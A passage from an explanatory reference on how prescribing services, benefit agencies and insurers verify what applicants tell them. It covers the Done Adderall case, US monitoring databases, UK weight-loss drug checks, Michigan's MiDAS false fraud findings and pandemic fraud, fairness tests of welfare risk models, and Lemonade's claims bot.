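A grand jury also indicted the company itself in December 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that it conspired with a Florida company, Mindful Mental Wellness, to provide easy access to over 40 million pills. Bloomberg Government's *Telehealth Firm Indicted on Alleged $100 Million Adderall Scheme* (2025) called the indictment highly unusual, because the department more often settles with corporations out of court.

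The trial evidence described a system that removed nearly every point at which a clinician might have said no:

- Done capped the first visit at half the length of a typical examination and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD. It fired clinicians who would not go along, or never hired them.
- After the diagnosis, an "auto-refill" feature sent the prescriber an automatic message that the patient wanted more. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician.
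- Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds.
- Brody personally prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 members, about 60 pills each, without evaluating any of them or reading a single record.

Clinicians kept authorising refills for some patients who were in hospital for involuntary psychiatric care and for some who had died. Three mothers testified that they had begged Done to stop prescribing to their children and that the company ignored them.

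A patient who wanted Adderall to sell or misuse hardly needed to lie well, since the probability of getting caught, p, was close to zero by design. Many patients may not have lied at all. Done spent over $40 million on social media advertising, and some of it persuaded people with other conditions, or with ordinary inattentiveness, that they had ADHD. Those people would have described their symptoms sincerely and still received a drug they did not need. False approvals can therefore also come from sincere patients whom the seller has misled, and measures aimed at lying patients do not prevent them.

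Done itself also deceived insurers and pharmacies. He, Brody and others sent insurers false requests to cover the pills, claiming for example that patients had already tried non-stimulant drugs without success. Insurers paid about $12.3 million. When national pharmacy chains blocked Done's prescriptions over safety concerns, the company falsely claimed to have strong compliance measures, and He set up a second entity to get around the blocks.

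Most operators lose from a false approval, but Done gained another monthly fee, at least until prosecutors intervened. A human signature on every prescription did not change that, because Done paid the people who signed and told them what to sign. Any prescribing service that earns money only when it approves a request has a weaker version of the same incentive, whether a doctor or an AI makes the decision.

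### The new federal rule

US law has long relied on the in-person visit as the main protection against this kind of business. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires a clinician to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet. The law is named after a young man who died at 18 from an overdose of the opioid painkiller Vicodin. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, and the doctor who prescribed it had never examined him in person.

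The government suspended the requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic and has extended the suspension four times. The latest extension, DEA and HHS's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), runs through 31 December 2026. A permanent rule, DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), takes effect the next day. It lets clinicians with a new special registration prescribe controlled substances remotely to patients they have never met.

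The rule sorts drugs partly by how badly people misuse them. An ordinary special registration covers Schedules III to V, which include sedatives such as Xanax. Prescribing Schedule II drugs, such as Adderall and oxycodone, requires an advanced registration. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven specialties that qualify: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. The DEA expects to open applications by 15 June 2027. Clinicians who apply by 15 August can keep prescribing while they wait for a decision.

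After receiving 6,475 public comments, the DEA dropped several parts of its January 2025 proposal. It removed requirements that at least half of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions come from in-person care, that prescriber and patient be in the same state, and that telemedicine platforms register separately. Dropping the platform registration looks questionable after the Done case, in which executives set the pay, the length of visits and the refill software. The new registrations apply to individual clinicians, and even a qualified specialist can sign a prescription in 30 seconds.

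The case for easier access is strong too. Without the rule, patients who had received their medicine by video for years would have needed an in-person examination before their next prescription. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), a Nevada psychiatrist said one of his rural patients might have to drive six hours for one. An in-person visit is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because doctors rarely spotted actors sitting in front of them. It may affect liars mainly by raising c, the cost of preparing the lie, since they would have to travel and perform face to face.

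The rule relies more heavily on a records check, which requires no skill at reading faces. Before prescribing, the clinician must check a state database for controlled drugs that pharmacies have already dispensed to the patient.

### How a prescription drug monitoring program works

Such a database is called a prescription drug monitoring program, and every US state now has one. The details vary, but the usual process is as follows.

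1. A pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug and reports it to the state, typically within a day. The report gives the patient's name and date of birth, the drug, the quantity, the number of days it should last, the prescriber and the pharmacy.
2. The state's software groups reports that appear to concern the same person, even if a pharmacy has misspelled the name or recorded an old address.
3. A clinician who is considering a prescription looks the patient up, often from within the clinic's own records system. If states have agreed to share data, the query can go to several of them at once.
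4. The clinician looks for warning signs, such as overlapping supplies, early refills or several prescribers who may not know about each other, and then decides.

The patient controls none of this except the name she gives at the pharmacy counter. The database also includes drugs she paid for in cash, which would not appear in an insurer's records.

A database check is very good at catching one lie, "nobody else is prescribing this for me". In the invented stimulant example from the start of this reference, a liar made an average profit of $160 when the system caught 30% of lies. If the liar already gets stimulants from another doctor, the check might raise the detection rate to 90%. With everything else unchanged, the liar would then lose $80 on average.

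Prescription records don't reveal a patient who lies to only one doctor. Someone who invents symptoms for the first time has an empty record, as does an honest new patient. Someone who sells the drugs from a single, regular prescription has a record that looks normal. So did a typical Done subscriber, who had one prescriber and one refill a month, at least if she used no other service.

State borders cause another problem. The DEA first proposed a nationwide check, then dropped it as impracticable. Under the final rule, the clinician must check the database of the patient's state, of the clinician's own state and of every state that shares data with either. The clinician must also check any other state where there is reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription, such as one where the patient travels or lives for part of the year. Often the clinician can learn about those states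 only by asking the patient. A patient collecting pills in a state outside the sharing agreements has a reason not to mention it, so the choice of which independent records to check depends here on what the patient says.

### Optional and compulsory checks

Many states built their databases years before they required anyone to use them, so economists could compare the two arrangements. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) makes this comparison for older and disabled Americans with Medicare drug coverage. Databases that clinicians could choose to consult had no measurable effect on signs of opioid misuse. Where the state required a check, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%.

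The effects were also larger where the law required checks in a broad range of circumstances than where it required them only if the clinician was suspicious. This fits well with the studies of actors, because if doctors suspect only about one feigning patient in ten, a rule that depends on their suspicion will miss most of the people it is meant to catch. An AI system that consults an independent record only when a conversation looks odd would have the same weakness. There is little reason to build it that way, since software can easily check every request.

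Later research suggests that compulsory checks also affect patients who show no sign of lying. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* (Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, 2020) compared Kentucky, which began requiring checks in 2012, with neighbouring Indiana. Kentucky's clinicians mainly responded by prescribing opioids to fewer people. They cut back most for patients whose records showed several prescribers, as the law intended, but also for patients with no such history, including people who needed a single short course. Some clinicians who had rarely prescribed opioids stopped altogether.

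A blank record gives a doctor no reason to refuse, so information can't explain all of the drop in prescribing. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2024) found that the effort of looking patients up also reduces prescribing. This gives operators a reason to make checks automatic, because the information is what deters liars, while the effort of looking it up burdens everyone.

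Refusing a prescription does not always end the harm either. *Must-Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and the Opioid Overdose Epidemic* (Kim, 2021) found that heroin deaths rose after states made checks compulsory, presumably because some people who lost access to pills turned to a more dangerous supply. A prescribing service that counted only its own false approvals would record those refusals as successes.

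### Risk scores and patients in pain

NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product that many states have connected to their databases, condenses two years of dispensing records into scores for busy clinicians who may not want to read them. Each patient gets separate scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and another for overdose risk. The scores rise with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the strength of the doses and the overlap between prescriptions. The company advises clinicians not to base a decision on the score alone.

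A score of this kind measures a pattern of dispensing that an honest patient can easily produce. Someone with cancer, a back injury and an anxiety disorder may see four specialists and use whichever pharmacy has the drug in stock. A doctor may think the score distinguishes her from a person who visits four doctors to collect pills, but it cannot.

Szalavitz (2021) described such a case in *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*, a *WIRED* article. A woman in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb, went into hospital for severe pain. Staff stopped her opioids and discharged her, and her gynaecologist then stopped treating her, citing her NarxCare report. The most likely explanation she could find was her dogs' medication. Vets had prescribed them opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, and the pharmacies had recorded the drugs under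 her name.

She had told no lies, and every entry in the record may have been accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusion from them. An independent record protects against dishonest patients because patients can't change it, but that may also make it hard for an honest patient to correct. She could have explained the dogs in a sentence if someone had shown her the entries and asked.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Oliva (2022) argued in *Dosing Discrimination* that it is likely to follow a pattern, because the inputs inflate scores for women and members of racial minorities with complex pain, for rural and uninsured people, and for patients with several illnesses. She called on the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate the scores. She relies more on how the inputs work than on a count of wrongful refusals, but the mechanism is plausible, because a person who lives far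 from a clinic or keeps losing insurance will change doctors and pharmacies more often.

An operator can act more safely on the raw record than on the score. The patient can confirm, explain or dispute a specific fact, such as "Another doctor prescribed this drug nine days ago", which she can't do with a score of 650.

### Weight-loss injections in Britain

Semaglutide and tirzepatide, sold for weight loss in Britain as Wegovy and Mounjaro, require a prescription but are neither intoxicating nor controlled drugs. People who don't meet the medical criteria may still want them badly, which gives them a strong motive to deceive. A ban limited to controlled substances, such as Utah's, would not cover these drugs.

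Lying to get weight-loss drugs is also easy. Doctors generally prescribe them to people with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, or somewhat less if they have a weight-related illness. A woman who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms has a BMI of 26. She can raise it to 30 on an online form by entering her weight as 87 kilograms. If one pharmacy rejects her, she can try another with a different number.

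The buyer pays the full price, so the pharmacy loses nothing when she lies and has a commercial reason not to check what she says too closely. She is the person most at risk, particularly if she has an eating disorder.

In February 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, tightened its guidance on supplying medicines remotely. Prescribers may no longer rely on a questionnaire alone for weight-loss drugs or for medicines that people are liable to misuse. The second group includes opioids and sedatives. It also includes laxatives, which anyone can buy in a shop, because people with eating disorders sometimes misuse them. The GPhC thus defined the group by how people use the drugs rather than by their legal status.

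For weight-loss drugs, the prescriber must independently verify the person's weight, height or BMI. Under the guidance, they can do this by seeing the person face to face or by video, consulting their clinical records, or contacting another health professional such as their GP. These methods differ in how much the buyer controls. A photograph that the buyer sends in is self-report. On a video call the buyer still chooses the camera angle and supplies the scales, but a 75-kilogram woman will have trouble passing for 87 kilograms if the prescriber asks her to stand up and step on them. A GP's record is fully independent, though the last weighing may be years old.

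A woman whose BMI really is 31 may be pregnant or have a history of bulimia, which weighing her would not reveal. In its April 2026 review, *Weight management medicines and services*, the GPhC therefore told prescribers to verify medical history as well as weight and height.

### What the regulator found

The review covers inspections and complaints from January 2024 to December 2025. In that period, 77 inspection reports mentioned weight-loss services. Inspectors rate each pharmacy on 26 standards, and the GPhC says that 106 of the 2,002 ratings for these reports (5.3%) were "not met" or in need of improvement.

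That percentage understates the problem because the failures were concentrated in a few standards. Forty-nine concerned the standard on identifying and managing risks, which each inspection rates once, so 49 of the 77 inspections (64%) found a problem with it. Thirty inspections, including some of those 49, found problems with delivering services safely. Some faults concerned out-of-date paperwork or follow-up care rather than deception, but a recurring one was the lack of any process for independently verifying weight.

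The GPhC received 1,307 concerns about weight-loss medicines, 208 in 2024 and 1,099 in 2025. About 11% involved poor verification of BMI. Members of the public raised most of these, describing forms that accepted a self-declared BMI or one supported only by photographs that a buyer could easily manipulate. Other concerns involved supplies to pregnant women, people with a history of eating disorders and under-18s.

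These are allegations, and the review did not follow up how investigations ended. The rise in 2025 is poor evidence that practice got worse. The GPhC attributes part of it to greater awareness of the new guidance, and a price increase for Mounjaro led to a burst of complaints unrelated to safety. The review pools inspections from before and after February 2025, so it cannot show whether the new rule worked. Inspections and complaints are also only indirect evidence about lying. A test purchase, in which someone orders the drug using a false weight, directly tests whether lies succeed, much as the actors did with doctors.

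Some sellers helped buyers to lie, a smaller-scale version of the problem at Done. One concern was a questionnaire that listed the disqualifying medicines, which showed buyers taking one of them which answer to avoid. That may have been carelessness, and a designer could fix it by asking an open question about what other medicines the person takes. The GPhC also received evidence of pharmacies joining online weight-loss forums to point out ways around eligibility checks, or to promote pharmacies that did not verify properly.

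GP practices complained that online prescribers were asking them to confirm that a weight-loss drug was suitable, which added to their workload and shifted the clinical decision onto them. An AI service that relied on GPs to independently verify patients' information would do the same unless it paid for their time.

The checks also caused problems for honest buyers. Some pharmacies asked people for photographs in tight clothing or underwear and wrongly told them that the GPhC required it. Wheelchair users who could not stand on ordinary scales sent in weights from a hoist scale, which weighs a person in a sling, but pharmacies rejected the readings as insufficient. The readings were better evidence than a photograph, but they were not in the form the pharmacies expected.

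## Unemployment and welfare benefits: mass fraud and false accusations

Unemployment benefits give almost any claimant some motive to deceive, because everyone can use cash, while only some patients want a stimulant or a weight-loss injection. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was first too suspicious of claimants and then too lax. Between 2013 and 2015 it used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, and it later withdrew most of the accusations. In 2020 it switched off many of its checks and paid billions of dollars on claims that were probably fraudulent.

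Michigan pays benefits to people who have lost a job through no fault of their own and are looking for another. Every two weeks, recipients confirm by phone or online that they still qualify. The obvious lies are hiding wages from a new job and describing a resignation as a layoff. Employers give the agency evidence about both, since they report wages every quarter and explain why a worker left. The wage reports are better evidence than the explanations, because employers fund the benefits and may have their own reasons for saying that somebody resigned.

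### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. Five claimants later sued the contractors and officials behind it, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the software worked. One aim was to make the agency more willing to punish claimants. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was "too punitive on the claimant".

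MiDAS first compared benefits with employers' wage reports and flagged cases where a person had received both in the same quarter. That test is very broad, since anyone who loses a job halfway through a quarter and then claims benefits meets it. To separate honest claimants from the rest, the agency needed to know which weeks each person had worked. It asked employers for a weekly breakdown, but when they didn't provide one, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally across all 13 weeks.

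Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no earnings. His employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. MiDAS spreads this out as $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, which hardly anyone with irregular work does. (Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the method better than it illustrates innocence.)

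MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. Three of the answers led automatically to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had just denied lying: that they needed the money, that someone else had filed the claim for them, and that someone else had done the fortnightly reporting. Ticking "I needed the money" explains why a person applied, and it is hard to see how the agency could treat it as a confession.

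Many people never answered. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. MiDAS reviewed over six years of claims, so it often contacted people who had found work long before and had no reason to log in. It also kept posting letters to addresses where earlier ones had been returned undelivered. Claimants had 10 days to respond online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS treated their failure to respond as proof that they had knowingly lied.

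The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* described the software as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed if-then rules that the agency had written, some of which went against the advice it had paid CSG for. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. It had also recommended that the questionnaire tell claimants what the evidence against them was and make clear that they had to answer, but the agency's new form did neither.

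### Penalties and the courts

Claimants whom the agency found guilty had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment for overpayments under $500 and four times otherwise, with interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, another of the five, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system began taking their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Some people first learned of the accusation when their refund did not arrive.

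A penalty this large should strongly deter lying, provided that honest people go unpunished. In the terms used earlier, a liar who gains V and faces F = 4V, with no cost of preparation, stops profiting once the agency catches 20% of lies, because V/(V + F) = 1/5. But if an honest claimant who has moved house is as likely to face the penalty as a liar, neither has any financial reason to tell the truth. False accusations therefore weaken the incentive that the penalty was supposed to create, as well as harming the people accused.

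Grant Bauserman's case shows how little an innocent person could do about a false accusation. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He objected on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing, and it returned the money. He sued, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process.

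The state had already turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, shortly after some claimants brought an earlier federal suit. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the settlement of that suit, which commits the agency to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain weekly wage figures, and delay collection while an appeal is pending. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

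Bauserman's suit ended in a $20 million settlement, which received final approval from a judge in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people. That is a small fraction of the 67,740 whose fraud cases MiDAS had handled in some way. In the federal case, the judge found "strong evidence" that the system's procedures failed basic requirements of due process, but refused to let the five claimants sue on behalf of everyone else because the errors had affected people so differently.

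### How many of the accusations were wrong?

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the state's review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who decided the original case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program flagged the case | 22,589 | 44% |

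The state reversed 43,928 findings in total, or 70%, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate, 93%, from an earlier review of the computer's decisions.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had still overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended to cheat. The reviewers also reversed every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and some of the people who ignored it may well have been lying. So the 85% measures how often the agency lacked adequate evidence of dishonesty, and the share of accused people who were honest could be somewhat lower.

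The 44% figure is more useful for judging whether human review would fix a system like this. Investigators did much better than the program, but nearly half of their findings were still reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for these reversals as of about halfway through the review. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already had relevant information that had arrived after the decision.

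Staff made these mistakes because they often worked from the same averaged wages and if-then rules as the software. In some cases, staff may not have decided anything. A state witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, but the system's log showed that automatic processing moved her cases through their last stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of all the findings came from fully automatic decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the 40,195 in the table unless the two counts use different definitions. Like the physicians in Utah's pilot, Michigan's examiners needed evidence the software didn't have, such as a weekly payslip.

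### Why most flags are wrong when fraud is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false accusations if few people are lying. Michigan's average fraud rate was 2.01% between July 2017 and July 2020, according to figures in the State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021). Suppose that 2% of claims are dishonest, and that a detector is right about 90% of dishonest claims and 90% of honest ones. Among 10,000 claims:

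| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 980 | 8,820 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,160 | 8,840 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged claims are dishonest, which is 15.5%. The general formula, with b for the share of claims that are dishonest, s for the share of dishonest claims that the detector flags and f for the share of honest claims that it flags by mistake, is

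share of flags that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Here that is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 15.5%. By coincidence, about 15% of MiDAS's computer-made findings also survived review. Nobody measured s or f for MiDAS, so the similarity doesn't show that it was a 90% detector.

An operator that wants more of its flags to be right should usually reduce f, the share of honest claimants it wrongly flags. Catching every liar instead of 90% of them would raise the share of flags that are right only from 15.5% to 17%. To make half of the flags right while still catching 90% of liars, the operator would have to reduce f from 10% to 1.8%, and to make nine in ten right, to 0.2%.

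A second check can clear many of the honest people who were flagged if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose everyone flagged goes through another check that is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. It confirms 162 of the 180 liars and 98 of the 980 honest people, so 62% of those confirmed are liars. If the second check repeats the reasoning of the first, as happened when Michigan's staff applied the same rules to the same averaged wages, it confirms nearly all 980 honest people.

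For a more recent audit, published in 2026, the Department of Labor's inspector general picked out 160 people in ten states whose claims looked potentially fraudulent. The states confirmed fraud in 20% of the $684,475 these people had received. The sample is small, and some of the remaining 80% may be fraud that the states failed to establish. Still, an agency that had cut off payment to all 160 people would have acted without confirmed fraud in most of the money.

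The same detector's flags are much more reliable when lying is common. If 30% of claims are dishonest, it flags 2,700 liars and 700 honest people out of 10,000 claims, so 79% of its flags are right. An operator that set its rules when lying was rare would need to revisit them when motives change, as they did very quickly in the spring of 2020.

### Paying on the claimant's word

When the pandemic closed businesses, weekly claims in Michigan rose from about 5,000 to a peak of more than 388,000. Congress added up to $600 a week to benefits and created a programme called Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for people ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover, such as the self-employed. The federal programmes required states to let applicants certify for themselves that they qualified.

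This both raised V and removed the most useful independent record. A self-employed hairdresser has no employer to report her wages, so in the wage database her honest application looks the same as one from somebody who has never done the work. The agency could have asked for tax returns or business records, but auditors found that its director had told staff not to question applicants who said they had been self-employed (The Washington Times, 2023).

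Michigan also removed checks that federal law had not asked it to remove. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020) summarises what Deloitte, a consulting firm that the state had hired, found:

- From 5 April to 19 May 2020, an error in the order of processing meant that the agency could pay a claim on the day it arrived, before the screening software had examined it.
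- In April the agency turned off many of the software's filters because they were flagging too many legitimate claims. It turned them back on on 22 May.
- It suspended a hold of 10 business days, during which employers could dispute a claim, and did not restore it until 24 September.
- It let people backdate ordinary claims to 1 March, so that a first payment could cover several months.
- It allowed people to prove their identity over the phone until 28 July.
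- It moved fraud investigators to the work of processing claims.

Each decision on Deloitte's list had a defensible purpose, even if together they look like a plan to make fraud profitable. Hundreds of thousands of people had lost their income and were waiting for benefits. The agency also had reason to be wary of accusing claimants, because software that flagged fraud too readily had harmed them five years earlier. The auditors found emails in which the director urged staff "not to find fraud against claimants", which was nearly the opposite of the advice the agency had followed when it bought MiDAS.

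The timing was unfortunate given the base-rate calculation. The agency had treated flags as proof in years when fraud was probably rare and most flags would have been wrong, then switched filters off when a flag was most likely to be right. Flagging a claim did not have to mean refusing it, but with 388,000 claims in a week, there were far too few investigators to examine the flagged ones, and any left unexamined would in practice have been delayed indefinitely.

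### Stolen identities and false claims about work

Deloitte distinguished imposter fraud, in which someone claims benefits in another person's name, from intentional misrepresentation, in which a real claimant lies about eligibility, for example by forging proof of income or omitting a disqualifying fact. The dollar estimates below come from the State of Michigan, and WGVU News (2021) reported the percentages.

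| | Imposter fraud | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated payments, March 2020 to September 2021 | $2.7–2.8 billion | $5.6–5.7 billion |
| Share of payments, March to October 2020 | 9.7% | 20.1% |
| Share of payments in the following fiscal year | 0.46% | 0.11% |

Identity checks work against imposters but, as in Utah, not against people who lie under their own names. Wage records can expose a claimant's hidden job, but they are a poor defence against identity thieves, who can choose victims with genuine work histories. An agency that buys better identity checks will therefore reduce fraud by imposters without changing the motive for claimants to lie under their own names.

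Imposters also have different incentives from people who claim under their own names. A claimant using her own name can lie about one claim, and the agency can take her tax refund if it catches her. An imposter can file under hundreds of names, possibly from abroad, so the threat of a penalty does little to deter fraud. By the end of 2021, state and federal authorities had charged 54 Michiganders with unemployment fraud, including five agency employees or contract workers accused of helping. The only dependable way to reduce an imposter's profit is to stop the payment before the agency sends it.

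The misrepresentation estimate needs more caution than the imposter estimate because it depends on what people intended, and MiDAS had shown how easily an honest mistake can look like a lie in the records. Another reason for caution is a state audit released in January 2023, which found that $10.2 billion had gone to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, Bridge Michigan reported. The agency had never required most of the people who received this money to attest that they met one of the 11 federal criteria, so they may have been ineligible without having lied about meeting them.

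The same audit found $3.3 billion in payments to people with no record of work or wages in Michigan. A missing record is suspicious for an ordinary claim, but it is expected from an honest self-employed applicant to PUA. In a random sample of 60 claims, auditors found that a third of applicants said they were self-employed in ways the agency should have followed up. This is evidence that the agency failed to make checks, but only indirect evidence that applicants lied.

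Detecting some errors required no judgement about intent. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) describes a later audit that found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims, including claims by people who were in prison. Checking claims against a list of prisoners would catch many of these, whatever the applicant said. But $245 million is well under 1% of the roughly $40 billion that Michigan paid during the pandemic, so such checks would have dealt with only a small part of the problem.

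Other states had similar trouble. In *Unemployment Insurance*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that fraud in unemployment programmes between April 2020 and May 2023 totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. GAO examined a sample of payments, matched them against federal databases and combined the results with a statistical model of claims. The Department of Labor objected that this method probably overstated the total, and GAO defended it.

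States had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023, about a twentieth of GAO's lower figure. The amount of fraud an agency catches can therefore be a poor guide to how much it misses. The states had recovered $1.2 billion, roughly 1% of the estimated fraud. Most of the people who lied kept the proceeds, so Becker's version of the incentive condition was the right one for them.

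### What the checks stopped, and whom they delayed

After Michigan restored its checks, likely fraud of both kinds fell from about 30% of payments to 0.57%. Deloitte estimated that the agency had prevented $43.7 billion in fraud by September 2021, more than the $34.5 billion it had paid in benefits. The restored filters, the employer hold and the demand for identity documents probably explain much of the improvement.

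Both numbers are uncertain. Deloitte could only count fraud that left some trace, and the audit found that the agency paid another $1.5 billion during 2021 on claims with no wage history. The $43.7 billion is an estimate of what attempted frauds would have cost had they succeeded. If some blocked applicants were honest people who gave up, that total includes their lost benefits as savings. The figures also don't separate the effects of each check, so it's unclear whether wage matching or identity checks stopped more fraud.

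The harm to honest claimants is harder to find. The employer hold delayed everybody by up to 10 business days, a long time for a household with no wages. The identity checks left the agency with hundreds of thousands of unresolved cases, the backlog that had led it to accept phone calls. In July 2021 the agency told about 700,000 people, many of whom it had already paid, that they had to prove their eligibility again. About 400,000 people eventually received waivers that let them keep the money.

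Michigan said at the end of 2021 that more than 99% of eligible claimants had received benefits. The state had paid 3.3 million people, so a shortfall of just under 1% could be about 33,000 people. The agency would also have had trouble counting eligible people who abandoned their applications at the identity check.

States have since expanded their defenses. *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) reports early results from a national survey in which state agencies describe frequent fraud attempts and a significant expansion of fraud-detection tools and identity verification. Michigan's experience suggests using the wage record to decide who needs the slower process. Applicants whose identity and recent wages both match can be paid quickly with little risk. Those without a wage record need a request for specific documents and a person to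 read them, because a missing record could mean either fraud or self-employment.

### Testing for fairness in Britain and Amsterdam

An agency that can't investigate everyone may use machine learning to choose whom to investigate. This avoids MiDAS's worst feature, since a flag leads to an inquiry and not directly to a penalty. But an investigation still takes up an honest claimant's time, worries them and often delays their payment, so it matters who gets flagged by mistake.

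The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses such a model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment, so advances are attractive to anyone who wants money before the full checks are complete. In December 2024 the department released an internal fairness analysis in response to a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model wrongly selected. The department had not yet tested for differences by race or sex. It argued that a member of staff always makes the final decision. That gives claimants some protection against a wrongful refusal, but it does not prevent needless investigations.

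In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. It had used a risk model that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and sent the riskiest to investigators. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw unusual access for an investigation of the system, which they published in June 2025. The city had chosen an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 factors, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender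 and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

The developers trained the model on the results of past investigations and then compared how often it wrongly flagged different groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though nationality had been left out. After the developers adjusted how much weight different cases had in training, the gap in their tests nearly closed.

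In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. The city ended it because the model had not improved accuracy and could not convincingly be called fair.

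The failure is fairly strong evidence that passing a fairness test on past cases does not guarantee fair results in use. It is weaker evidence about machine learning in general, since a city with more data or better records might have built a more accurate model. But even if Smart Check had been more accurate, an honest applicant could not have lowered her score by telling the truth, which is also a limitation of NarxCare's scores. An honest applicant who has moved four times in a year can have the same number of addresses as a dishonest one.

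## Insurance claims paid on photographs and documents

Michigan could check a benefit claimant's story against the employer's quarterly wage reports. Insurers have no similar record of who still owns a particular coat, so they decide small claims mostly from what the customer sends in. Because the sums are modest and customers want a quick answer, these claims are an obvious job for software. Lemonade, a US insurer that sells renters, home, pet and car policies, has built its business around automating them. Lemonade (2026) reported 3.52 million customers for the third quarter of the year.

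### A stolen coat, step by step

In December 2016 a Lemonade customer claimed for the theft of a parka worth $979. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017), the company's claims bot, AI Jim, took three seconds to compare the claim with the customer's policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approve the claim and send payment instructions to the bank.

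Today, a customer with a stolen coat would go through roughly the following steps, which Lemonade describes on its website and in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*).

1. She tells the bot what happened. AI Jim takes the first report of 96% of claims.
2. Software checks whether her policy was active and whether the loss exceeds her deductible, the part of any loss that the customer bears.
3. She sends evidence. For a theft this means a receipt or a note of where and when she bought the coat, and in some cases a police report. An insurer handling damage would want photographs and a repair invoice or estimate.
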